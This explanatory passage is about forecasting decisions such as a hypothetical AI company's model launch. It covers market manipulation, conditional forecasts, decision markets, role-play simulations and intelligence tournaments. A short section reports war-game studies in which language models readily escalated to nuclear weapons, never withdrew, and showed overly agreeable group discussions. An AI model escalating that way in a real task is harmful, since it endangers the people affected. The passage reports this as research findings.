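The public would sometimes prefer a forecast that turns out to be wrong. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that different forecasts of an Ebola outbreak may provoke different responses, and the most accurate forecast may not lead to the fewest deaths. If a 60% forecast of a serious AI accident prompts a company to prevent it, the forecaster's score suffers even though the forecast was probably very useful.

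### Betting on an outcome you control

An actor who can cause an event can bet on it first, which economists call outcome manipulation. If the contract on Heron's release by April 1 trades at 70 cents, a bet against it costs about 30 cents. An engineer who buys 10,000 of these bets for $3,000 and then finds a reason to delay the launch until April 2 makes a $7,000 profit. A ban on insiders like the one in the Mythos contract would forbid her trade, but enforcing it requires someone to detect the trade.

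*Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models two people, Alice and Bob, who each have private information, may trade in turn, and then both help decide the outcome. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict what he will honestly do, and the price is informative. If he is likely to trade, the two in effect collude. In one common type of market, Alice moves the price from 50% to 20% or 80%, Bob moves it the rest of the way to 0% or 100%, and both then act to bring about the outcome they bet on. An observer can learn about their arrangement from the price, but very little about what the market was meant to measure. So if the deciding actor is outside the pool, at least nobody in it can rig the result.

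Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, asked whether one can pay forecasters without ever rewarding them for doing harm. They describe every scoring rule that does this and also rewards honesty. Some rules reward honesty but also reward sabotage. Suppose Northgate pays an employee $100 × (1 − squared error) for forecasting whether Heron will launch on time. If she thinks the chance is 50% and says so, she expects $75. If she sabotages the launch and forecasts 0%, she gets $100.

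If she also gets a $100 bonus when the launch happens, she can expect to earn $125 from honest work and still $100 from sabotage. In general, her expected pay becomes $100 × (1 + p²), which rises with the chance p of a launch, so she never gains by lowering it. The bonus doesn't depend on her forecast, so it gives her no reason to misreport.

This is expensive because everyone capable of sabotage needs a bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any mechanism of this kind must in the worst case pay out on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. An ordinary market can pay many traders from one limited budget because each earns money only for improving on the previous price. The organizer must also be sure which outcome is good, because a bonus for launching Heron gives the safety team a reason to overlook a failed test.

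Manipulation is most tempting where changing the outcome costs little. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, reports that researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found trading anomalies in bitcoin just as Polymarket's five-minute contracts on it settled. Manipulation harms bystanders even if they never trade with the manipulator. In an example from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that, because of manipulation, pays out only 47% of the time.

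Nobody can move a model launch for five minutes and then move it back. A delay could cost Northgate millions, so its executives would be foolish to cause one to win a few thousand dollars. The engineer is a bigger worry because she would keep the winnings while Northgate bore the cost.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event on the assumption that another occurs, such as "harm, given that the government intervenes". Some surveys of AI experts include questions of this form. Because governments tend to intervene when danger is already high, the difference between this forecast and "harm, given that the government does not intervene" does not isolate the effect of intervening.

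Suppose that after a safety scare the situation is one of these:

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scares | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the government intervenes | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of harm if it does not | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of harm if it does | 25% | 2.5% |

Intervening halves the chance of harm in both high-danger and low-danger cases. But because four-fifths of interventions happen in high-danger cases, harm follows 20.5% of interventions and only about 7% of the cases that the government leaves alone. A perfectly calibrated pool would report these two numbers, and a careless reader would conclude that intervening nearly triples the risk. Measuring the effect of intervening requires comparing the two policies across all scares. Always intervening would give a 7% chance of harm, and never intervening would give 14%.

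If forecasters knew the level of danger, they could compare outcomes with and without intervention at that level. But the government may be acting on test results that outsiders haven't seen, and then the intervention is itself evidence that the danger is high. The more private information the deciding actor has, the less outsiders can learn from a conditional forecast about the effect of its choice.

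### Decision markets and the lottery

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to guide decisions. In a decision market, the organizer opens a separate market for each option, with contracts on the outcome if the decider picks that option. The decider chooses after seeing the prices, and the organizer cancels all trades on the options not chosen.

If the government keeps deciding on secret evidence, these markets will reproduce the misleading 20.5% and 7%. It could promise to follow the prices instead, but then a trader may have no reason to reveal that the favorite option is bad. Suppose the market price implies that an option has an 80% chance of success, and she knows the chance is 20%. If she sells until the price is 20%, the government picks something else and the organizer cancels her trade, so she earns nothing for preventing the mistake.

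An adviser whose pay depends on accuracy has a related conflict of interest. Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such an adviser will push the decider toward whichever action is easiest to predict.

The proposed fix is to make the decision partly at random. Every option keeps at least a small probability of selection, and the organizer divides gains and losses on the selected option by that probability. If the unpopular option has a 5% chance, a $100 gain on it becomes $2,000, paid one time in twenty, so the trader's expected gain is again $100. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) credits this weighting to Chen and colleagues (2011). Under this weighting, a forecaster's expected reward no longer depends on how the decision is made, as long as every option remains possible.

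A lottery also separates the effect of intervening from the danger that would otherwise prompt it. If chance alone decides when the government intervenes, dangerous cases are as common among the interventions as among the rest, and the conditional forecasts become the 7% and 14% that a policymaker wants. This requires officials to obey the lottery even when their own evidence favors the opposite decision.

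A minister is very unlikely to agree to a 5% chance of letting a dangerous model through. Cutting the chance to one in a thousand would turn the $100 gain, or a $100 loss, into $100,000, which few traders could risk. A company could more easily randomize something minor, such as which of two customer groups gets a new model first. Hudson proposes instead that several experts compete for a fixed total reward, which removes their incentive to influence the choice. A lottery would then not be needed to keep the experts honest, but a government could still act on its own secret evidence.

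### How often a forecast moves anyone

Most forecasts about AI probably have too few readers to affect the decisions they predict. Manifold, which hosts a very large number of prediction markets, had about 10,000 active users when Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the experiment reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Northgate also knows far more about its own plans than traders do, so it can learn from the market price only what others expect. If publishing a forecast of p made the chance of a release 0.6 − 0.02p, a forecaster who ignored the effect and published 60% would be off by about one percentage point. That error would add roughly 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, about a thousandth of the improvement from seeing the secret minutes.

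Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prominent prices sometimes matter because people know that others are looking at them too, and can coordinate around them even if they are wrong. After Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day, and donors and party officials could see both the debate and the odds. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused their alarm, and cites earlier research that found public forecasts have mixed effects, which are often overstated.

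Nechepurenko expects a price move to influence people if it lasts, if many traders share in it and if they agree on its direction. The debate raised Donald Trump's price on Polymarket by 11 cents, but only 2 cents remained four hours later. The attempt to assassinate him the next month raised it by almost as much, and the whole gain lasted. Nechepurenko's index therefore predicts a much stronger social effect for the assassination attempt. But the index does not measure what donors or officials did, and he had to assume how concentrated the trading was.

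His argument that elites respond to forecasts much more than voters do is more relevant to AI. A public forecast might have to reach millions of voters to swing an election, but it could affect Northgate by reaching only its chief executive or the official who can stop the launch. The number of readers is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast about a single decision is reflexive.

Someone trying to influence such a reader might try to move the price. Rasooly and Rozzi made random bets in 817 Manifold markets, each large enough to shift the price by five percentage points. Other traders partly reversed the shifts, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or a matching market on another site. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated wealthy, biased traders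 and found that they distort prices temporarily, and for longer if others follow the price or learn slowly. The paper describes the question of how prediction markets affect real politics as unresolved.

The markets that are cheapest to manipulate therefore usually have the fewest readers, which limits the danger. The exception would be an obscure market on a company's launch that journalists start quoting because they have no other number to cite.

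An organizer can check for reflexivity by asking forecasters how likely the release would be if the site published 15%, and how likely if it published 85%. For most questions the two answers should be nearly the same. In the example with the nervous officials, they would be 72.5% and 37.5%. The organizer should then either publish 53%, the forecast that would stay accurate once published, or keep the forecast sealed until Northgate has decided.

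## Experiments that act out the decision with people or language models

Nobody outside Northgate can attend the meeting where its executives will decide about Heron, but a forecaster can write down what is publicly known about each executive, assign their roles to volunteers and see what the volunteers decide. The volunteers won't discover a failed safety test this way. They might still predict the decision better than ordinary forecasters when the executives haven't made up their minds, because the volunteers have to argue their way to a decision, as the executives will.

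In what forecasters call a simulated interaction, people role-play the parties to a real conflict, and the decision they reach serves as the forecast. Most of the evidence on the method's accuracy comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong.

### A dispute over a dam

Green (2005) used a 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq as a test case in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun filling the reservoir, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia then called the two sides to a meeting.

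He renamed the countries Midistan and Deltaland and described their quarrel in a page or two, drawing mostly on a news digest of the time. The five roles were a foreign minister and a military adviser for each country, and a mediator from a rich neighbor. Each role had a short brief. Deltaland's minister, for example, learned that his country relied on the river for farming and drinking water, and that he answered to a president who had come to power in a coup. The players had to end the meeting with one of three statements: Midistan will release more water, Deltaland has ordered the bombing of the dam, or Deltaland has declared war.

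In the real dispute, Syria released more water. Nine of the ten student groups that acted out the meeting reached that decision. Six of the eight game theorists predicted it from the same material, as did about half of the students who read the material and used only their judgment. A random pick would be right a third of the time.

Green (2002) describes the procedure in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Each player reads a single role, adopts it, and only then reads about the conflict. The players put on name badges and meet in groups with one person per role. They may improvise and talk privately as long as they stay in character. Most of Green's sessions lasted between half an hour and an hour. At the end, each player ticks the group's decision on a list. If time ran out before the group decided, each player ticks the decision it would probably have reached. The other forecasters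 choose from the same list without role-playing.

### Results from eight conflicts

By 2005 Green had results for eight conflicts: 105 forecasts from simulated interactions, 101 from game theorists and 354 from students using unaided judgment. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided students | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
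|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker offers supermarkets a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Phone company makes a hostile takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
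| Iraq and Syria dispute the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses demand a pay rise | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average, each conflict counting equally | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Game theorists did no better than students, and neither group did much better than chance. This would have surprised most people. When Green asked 77 academics, students and others interested in conflicts how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing students.

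A forecaster who ran several role-plays of each conflict and took the most common decision would have been right in seven of the eight cases. The game theorists' most common answer was right in three. The role-plays were wrong about the museum occupation, where the government gave the artists everything they wanted. The most common decision among the 14 groups was to extend the artists' support for only two or three years. Running more groups would probably just have made the wrong answer look more certain.

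To get a probability, one can use the share of groups that reached each decision. On the decisions the parties really made, the average squared error is then 0.18 for simulated interaction, 0.53 for game theorists and 0.52 for giving every option an equal chance. (This is not a full Brier score, which would also count the rejected options.)

The share of role-plays that end in each decision can be useful even when the most common decision is wrong. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and its publisher, Wiley. Unaided forecasters gave cancellation of the contract a 12% chance, while 42% of the role-plays ended in cancellation, as did the real talks. A 42% forecast of cancellation would have justified some preparation, even though a settlement still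 looked more likely.

People often advise forecasters to imagine themselves in the other side's position, which takes much less effort than organizing a role-play. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this advice on nine conflicts by asking people to consider how each party would view the conflict before predicting its outcome. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, and 103 second-year university students were right 33% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

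Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found little difference in accuracy. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, the experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence ones 41%. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust experts' forecasts more when they are confident.

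### Why acting might beat thinking

Suppose Northgate's head of sales wants to launch in March, and the head of safety says she will agree only if the engineers remove Heron's hacking abilities. The engineers say this would take until May. The chief executive then suggests selling the full model to 20 trusted customers. Nobody had proposed this before the meeting, and it would not count as a public release.

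A lone forecaster would have to predict each of these moves and the reply to it. With two plausible replies at each of four steps, there are 16 ways the meeting could go, and most people settle on one or two. A role-play group also follows only one path, but its members don't have to foresee it, because each only has to respond to what the others have just said. Ten groups sample ten paths, and the more likely endings should come up more often.

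Taking a side also changes how people read the evidence. Green cites an experiment in which participants all read the same case file, half as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's. Each group's estimates of a fair judgment favored its own client. An even-handed reader may well therefore underestimate how stubborn both sides will be.

The clearest example comes from the privately owned Contact Energy, which wanted to know how its new competitors would behave after the New Zealand government split up a state electricity generator in 1999. It had its own executives play the competitors' managers. The executives behaved so differently from what they believed would happen that the company ignored the exercise. A manager later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it shows the same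 people reaching different answers when they acted out the decisions than when they only thought about them.

But interaction between opponents can't be the whole explanation, because role-playing also worked in a case without opponents. In one part of Green's first study, participants played the board of a drug company deciding what to do about Panalba, a dangerous drug. Nobody played the patients or the regulator. The role-plays matched the real decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided forecasters, so sitting in a meeting and speaking for the company seems to have been enough to improve accuracy.

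Panalba is the case most like Northgate's launch meeting, and the only one in which game theorists did best, at 84%. Green suggests this is because the real board acted much like the self-interested decision-maker of economic theory. If a forecaster has good reason to think that Northgate will do whatever is most profitable, she may not need a role-play to work out what that is.

### Structured analogies

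Another way to forecast a decision is to look at how similar decisions turned out. People often do this, but they tend to stop at the first case that supports what they already think. In the structured analogies method, experts list similar past cases, rate how similar they are, and forecast from how those cases ended.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school curriculum. He asked his colleagues how long they would need to prepare a proposal, and they guessed between 18 and 30 months. Then he asked the most experienced of them to think of comparable teams. This colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team eventually took eight years to finish.

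In the formal method, an organizer describes the conflict and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar cases as she can, rates each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one of the possible decisions. The organizer then uses the outcome of each expert's most similar case as that expert's forecast.

Experts often ignore their own evidence, so they do not make the final forecast. In the 22 instances where an expert's prediction contradicted her analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, while the organizer's rule would have been right 45%.

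Across the eight conflicts, forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts' unaided judgment, and they were more accurate in seven of the eight. Accuracy was 56% when experts thought of two or more cases and 38% when they thought of only one. When experts had two or more cases and direct experience of the closest one, accuracy reached 60%, about the same as for the role-plays.

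That last figure comes from only 23 forecasts, all by experts who happened to remember more analogies. The second analogy may have improved their forecasts, or they may already have been better forecasters, so pressing a reluctant expert for another analogy might not help.

One completed questionnaire, on the phone-company takeover, shows how the method can fail. The expert, who had more than 20 years' experience, listed a bank takeover (8 out of 10 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). Applying the rule to the bank case gave a forecast of a takeover at about the price on offer. But the target company sold only its mobile business, the outcome she had matched to the facilities merger, her least similar case. Only one of the 12 structured-analogies forecasts for this takeover was right.

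For Heron, almost anyone would list Mythos, and few other launches are like it. Five experts who all rely on Mythos provide little more evidence than one, as with five outsiders who read the same leak. The method is probably more useful for questions about governments, which have long restricted and licensed dangerous products.

### How much weight the results can bear

The 105 role-play forecasts cover only eight conflicts, and ten groups acting out the same dispute from the same brief are not ten independent tests. If we count each conflict as one observation, the role-plays beat the game theorists by 31 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 41 points. The role-plays were more accurate in all eight conflicts, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the two methods were equally good. To check whether one unusual case had produced the result in the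 first study, Armstrong left out each of its five interactive conflicts in turn. The role-plays' accuracy stayed between 56% and 69%.

So chance is an unlikely explanation. A more serious concern is that the forecasters received a list of possible decisions, and in six of the eight cases the researchers compiled it after they knew the outcome. A real forecaster has to write the list before the decision is made. In May 2026, hardly anybody listing what might happen to Mythos would have included a launch under a new name and a shutdown three days later.

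Knowing the outcome can also influence how a writer describes the situation. Green wrote the steelmaker case after watching a documentary about the real decision, which was to buy two plants. The description mentions that the chairman prefers two, and the chairman's brief adds that he is "not averse to using [his] authority to take control of a meeting". Only about a third of the unaided students, who had the same description, predicted two plants, so these hints did not make the answer obvious. But they may have helped more in the role-plays, where someone playing the chairman could act on them.

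The researchers wrote the lists in advance for the football and nurses' disputes. In those two cases the role-plays averaged 71%, the game theorists 40% and the unaided students 39%, so role-playing still had the advantage. However, Green counts the 1982 football strike as a long one, which the list defined as a strike that cancelled half or more of the regular season's games. Teams played nine of their 16 scheduled games that year, so the strike cancelled slightly less than half. By the wording of the list, the right answer was arguably a strike of medium length.

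Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched the real decision, and most of them thought that no option fully matched it in the nurses', pay-grade and Euphrates disputes. When forecasts were rated by usefulness instead of counted as exact matches, the role-plays averaged 6.6 out of 10, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1.

The comparison with game theory is weaker than the comparison with unaided judgment. For his first study, Green contacted 558 people on game theory mailing lists, and 21 of them sent forecasts. They worked for free and spent about 40 minutes on each case. There is no evidence that they built formal models, and some who declined said that game theory did not suit the problems. The results therefore show how well game theorists forecast when they spend little time on a case. A consultant with a month and a formal model might do better, although the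 theorists who spent longer on a case were no more accurate.

Both researchers also favor role-playing. Armstrong wrote in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that he had worked on forecasting since 1960 and had never seen a method produce such large improvements. He and his colleagues had collected most of the role-play data for Green's first study. Armstrong expected the journal's reviewers to reject that study, so with the editor's permission he told Green it would be published if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. Armstrong disclosed all of this himself and asked believers in game theory to repeat the experiments.

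Other commentators on the first study suggested that some conflicts might suit game theorists better. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied that the criticisms did not threaten his conclusion. He then added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast before: the Euphrates, the takeover and the pay grade. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on these, while the role-plays scored 63%. Adding these conflicts was a fair response to the critics, but Green also ran the new tests himself. In 2005 he found only Armstrong's and his own comparisons of reasonable methods for predicting decisions in conflicts.

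The advantage over unaided judgment is probably real, because the unaided students chose from the same lists and did much worse. The 62% figure is probably too high for a forecast made in advance by someone who doesn't know which facts will matter.

### Students in place of leaders

The most obvious objection is that a 20-year-old student may not decide as a foreign minister or the head of an AI company would. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) itself advises choosing players who somewhat resemble the people they represent.

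Green's attempts to cast people suited to their roles made little difference. In one session of the steelmaker case, he had students who considered themselves natural leaders play the chairman, and students who were good with numbers play the finance and planning roles. Five of these eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the nine ordinary groups. He also had two groups of experienced managers, negotiators and mediators play the nurses' dispute. Neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but both correctly predicted how it would have ended. These samples are far too small to rule out a moderate advantage for experienced players.

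Political scientists have much more evidence on how leaders differ from everyone else. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2020), Joshua Kertzer combined 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. An experiment might, for example, change one detail of a crisis to see whether support for using force went up. The two groups usually responded in much the same way. Kertzer concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites make decisions. He attributes many of the gaps between elite and public opinion on foreign policy to the groups' demographic makeup rather than to expertise.

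This only partly answers the objection, because the experiments measure how much a change in the situation shifts people's choices, and two groups can shift by the same amount from different starting points. For example, a failed safety test might lower support for a launch from 90% to 60% among executives and from 60% to 30% among students. Support falls by 30 points in both groups, but only among the executives does a majority still want to launch.

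Experienced negotiators also bargain differently from students. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, from 2014, Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 policy and business leaders play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. The leaders were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and the more experienced leaders demanded more. Students playing Northgate and the Commerce Department might therefore reach a deal that the real officials and executives would refuse.

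Role-plays are also least convincing when one unusual person decides alone. Companies and governments constrain their leaders, so a role-player under the same pressures may respond as the leader would. But if Northgate's founder has made up her mind and ignores her staff, there is no interaction to simulate. The forecast then depends on how well the organizer, who is also an outsider, describes her in the brief.

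### Language models as stand-ins

A stand-in is a person or language model that plays or answers for a deciding actor who cannot be asked. Language models are attractive stand-ins because they are cheap. Green estimated that ten role-plays of a conflict cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description. By comparison, a model can play all the parts in a thousand meetings overnight.

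The best-known comparison with human experts, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), tested OpenAI models that are now outdated. Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had the models simulate the teams. The models and the experts agreed a good deal at a high level but differed significantly in particular actions. The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it decided for the whole team at once or first wrote out a discussion among the team's members.

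Those discussions were poor, with what the researchers call a "farcical harmony" among the simulated players. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. If acting out a conflict works because people argue and refuse to give way, these simulations lacked the main thing that makes it work.

Models have improved a lot since then and play roles more convincingly, but that does not make them good predictors of what leaders will do. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's intentions with some sophistication, but they readily escalated to nuclear weapons, and none ever chose to give way or withdraw, however bad its position. Real leaders sometimes do, as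 Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. Payne concludes that such simulations need to be calibrated against how humans reason.

Neither study measures how often a stand-in predicts a real decision, because the crises were invented. Simulations of real committees come closer. In *FOMC In Silico* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair built agents to represent the members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and had them act out its July 2025 meeting. The members' speeches and past votes are public, so an agent has a lot to draw on. But a single meeting can't establish an accuracy rate, and an AI company's leadership publishes no comparable record of who argued for what.

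More information about a person makes a better stand-in. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted people's answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But these were volunteers with nothing to hide, answering questions about their own attitudes. Northgate's chief executive would have to agree to the interview and answer honestly, and if she were willing to do that, forecasters could ask her about Heron directly.

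A model can also seem to predict a decision that was described in its training data, a problem called leakage. Green's eight conflicts would now make a bad test for this reason. He and Armstrong prepared the full descriptions for publication online. The football case uses the real names of the league and the union's leader, and the training data of any large model very likely includes the fact that the players went on strike in 1982. Disguising a case offers little protection, since a capable model can probably connect two arid countries, a new dam and the date June 3, 1975 with the Euphrates.

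Green asked his human forecasters whether they recognized a case and dropped the answers of those who had identified it. This check is less reliable with a model, because its training data may influence its forecast even if it does not name the case. The safest test is to record the simulation's forecast before anyone has made the decision.

Repeating a simulation many times can also give a false impression of certainty. If 700 of 1,000 simulated meetings end with Heron's release, the sampling error is less than three percentage points. But extra runs, like extra outsiders, cannot supply a fact that is missing from the brief, and if the model tends to be too agreeable, that bias will affect all 1,000 meetings.

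Simulated meetings can also help an organizer judge whether a missing fact is worth pursuing, as can asking forecasters how much it would change their answers. If the fact is a test result, she could run some meetings with a pass and others with a fail, and compare how often each version ends in a launch. The real executives may be more or less sensitive to the result than the simulated ones.

### Role-playing the AI race

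Intelligence Rising is a role-play game in which players represent governments and leading AI companies as the technology advances. They choose research projects, spend money, make deals and sometimes sabotage one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between the players tended to be destabilizing, and players usually needed international cooperation to avoid disaster.

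The paper relies on observations by the people who ran the games. It doesn't compare the players' choices with what companies and governments later did, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for any game about an AI race. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, used war games while preparing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. Readers can check the scenario's dates against events, but this mostly tests its writers, who decided what to take from the games.

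These games would be hard to score as forecasts even if somebody tried. They cover years in an afternoon, so by the third turn the players are reacting to events that happened only in the game. If they agree to a treaty after an imaginary cyberattack in 2028, and no such attack happens, there is almost no way to tell whether the real decision-makers would have agreed to one. The games are also meant to help people explore possibilities and notice risks, and a surprising game may be more useful for that than a probable one.

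A short game about one real decision is much easier to score. In February, the organizer could write two pages about Northgate and a list of options that includes "something else". She would recruit ten groups of five people to play the chief executive, the heads of safety and sales, an engineer and a Commerce Department official. Each player would privately write down a forecast before receiving a role, so that she could later see whether acting out the meeting had improved it.

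Suppose seven of the ten groups released Heron before April 1. With so few groups, the share in a very large number of role-plays could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so she shouldn't simply publish 70%. If the ordinary pool's forecast is 50% and she trusts the two methods about equally, she might publish 60%. To find out whether she should give the role-plays more weight, she would have to repeat the exercise on a few dozen decisions and wait for them to resolve.

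## Tournaments on what governments will do

Researchers have scored far more forecasts about governments than about AI companies, and most came from people with no link to the leaders concerned. A few studies compared outsiders with analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secrets. These comparisons are about the closest anyone has come to measuring how much accuracy a pool loses without the decision-maker's private information.

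The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first big study of this kind, from the 1980s to 2003. He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to assign probabilities to possible futures, often whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that their forecasts were little more accurate than giving each option an equal chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended past trends. The experts were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it. The better forecasters, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many ideas, while the worse ones, whom he called hedgehogs, explained most things with one big idea.

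IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, then paid for a contest, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), to find something better. It picked five teams from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, a summary by members of the winning team. A typical question might be whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. ACE ended in 2015.

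The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It taught volunteers to start from base rates and watch for common biases, put them in teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each year it moved the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their accuracy then rose instead of falling back toward the average, so their earlier success was probably not just luck. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that finer answer scales also helped.

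According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's leaders reported beating the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and their university rivals by 30% to 70%. They also reported that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared elite crowds with ordinary ones and found that choosing the right people mattered more than choosing between a market and a poll.

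These margins are averages over questions as different as whether a dictator will test a bomb, which he can decide alone, and what the price of oil will be, which nobody decides. Nobody seems to have published a count of the ACE questions that one leader could settle, or separate scores for them. If they made up a fifth of the total, the forecasters could have scored 0.25 on them, no better than always answering 50%, and still had an excellent-looking overall score of 0.114 by scoring 0.08 on the rest.

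Tournaments also tend to ask whether something dramatic will happen within a few months, and usually it doesn't. If 5% of such events occur, a forecaster who always answers 5% can expect a Brier score of 0.0475 without understanding the leaders involved.

### Whether secrets help

Intelligence analysts get some of a foreign government's private information from intercepts and human sources, though they aren't insiders. In 2010 US officials opened a prediction market for analysts on a classified network, with trading in points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there.

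Seth Goldstein, who managed ACE, and his colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's most accurate method beat the classified market by 34.7%. That method combined recent forecasts from selected members of the public, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and moved the resulting probability closer to 0% or 100%.

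Outsiders did less well when their forecasts were combined in other ways, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research. The project's own prediction market, open to people without clearances, did about as well as the classified one, while a simple average of the public's forecasts did notably worse.

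Comparing the two markets is the fairest test of whether secret information helped, because they worked in much the same way, and the comparison gives no sign that it did. But the classified market had fewer traders than a good market has, which probably made its prices less accurate. A commenter on the Arb review, who had co-written a white paper on the subject, added that analysts may have bet outside their own fields, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the ruble. The same commenter cited experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret, which could cancel out some of its value.

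The comparison could also have missed a benefit limited to a few questions. Suppose intelligence revealed the answer to one question in twenty, or about seven of the 139, and the public could do no better than a 50% forecast on those. Access would give the analysts a large advantage on those questions but lower their average Brier score by only 0.0125, a difference that noise could easily hide.

US agencies made little use of their market, and its funding ran out in 2020. One official guessed that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons. Of those interviewed, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics and 56% mentioned a lack of interest in probability estimates.

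### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

The popular version of Goldstein's result appeared in The Washington Post on November 1, 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to secrets. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say they don't know what figures Ignatius had seen.

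The formula that beat analysts by 30% in Goldstein's comparison drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters, and the comparison had no pool made up only of superforecasters. A 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues later credited the win to the superforecasters. Goldstein's team picked the formula after seeing how each one scored, though several others scored within 2% of it.

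Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer the indirect defense that, in the following year, a market restricted to superforecasters was about as accurate as the winning formula. This argument combines two comparisons from different years, and their company sells superforecasters' predictions, but it makes a large gap in accuracy between superforecasters and the formula less likely.

The claim that amateurs forecast better than professional analysts is roughly right if it means that a well-tuned formula combining thousands of amateurs' forecasts beat a thinly traded market of analysts. Nobody compared individuals, so there is no support for the claim that a talented amateur beats a professional with a security clearance.

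### Forecasts inside intelligence reports

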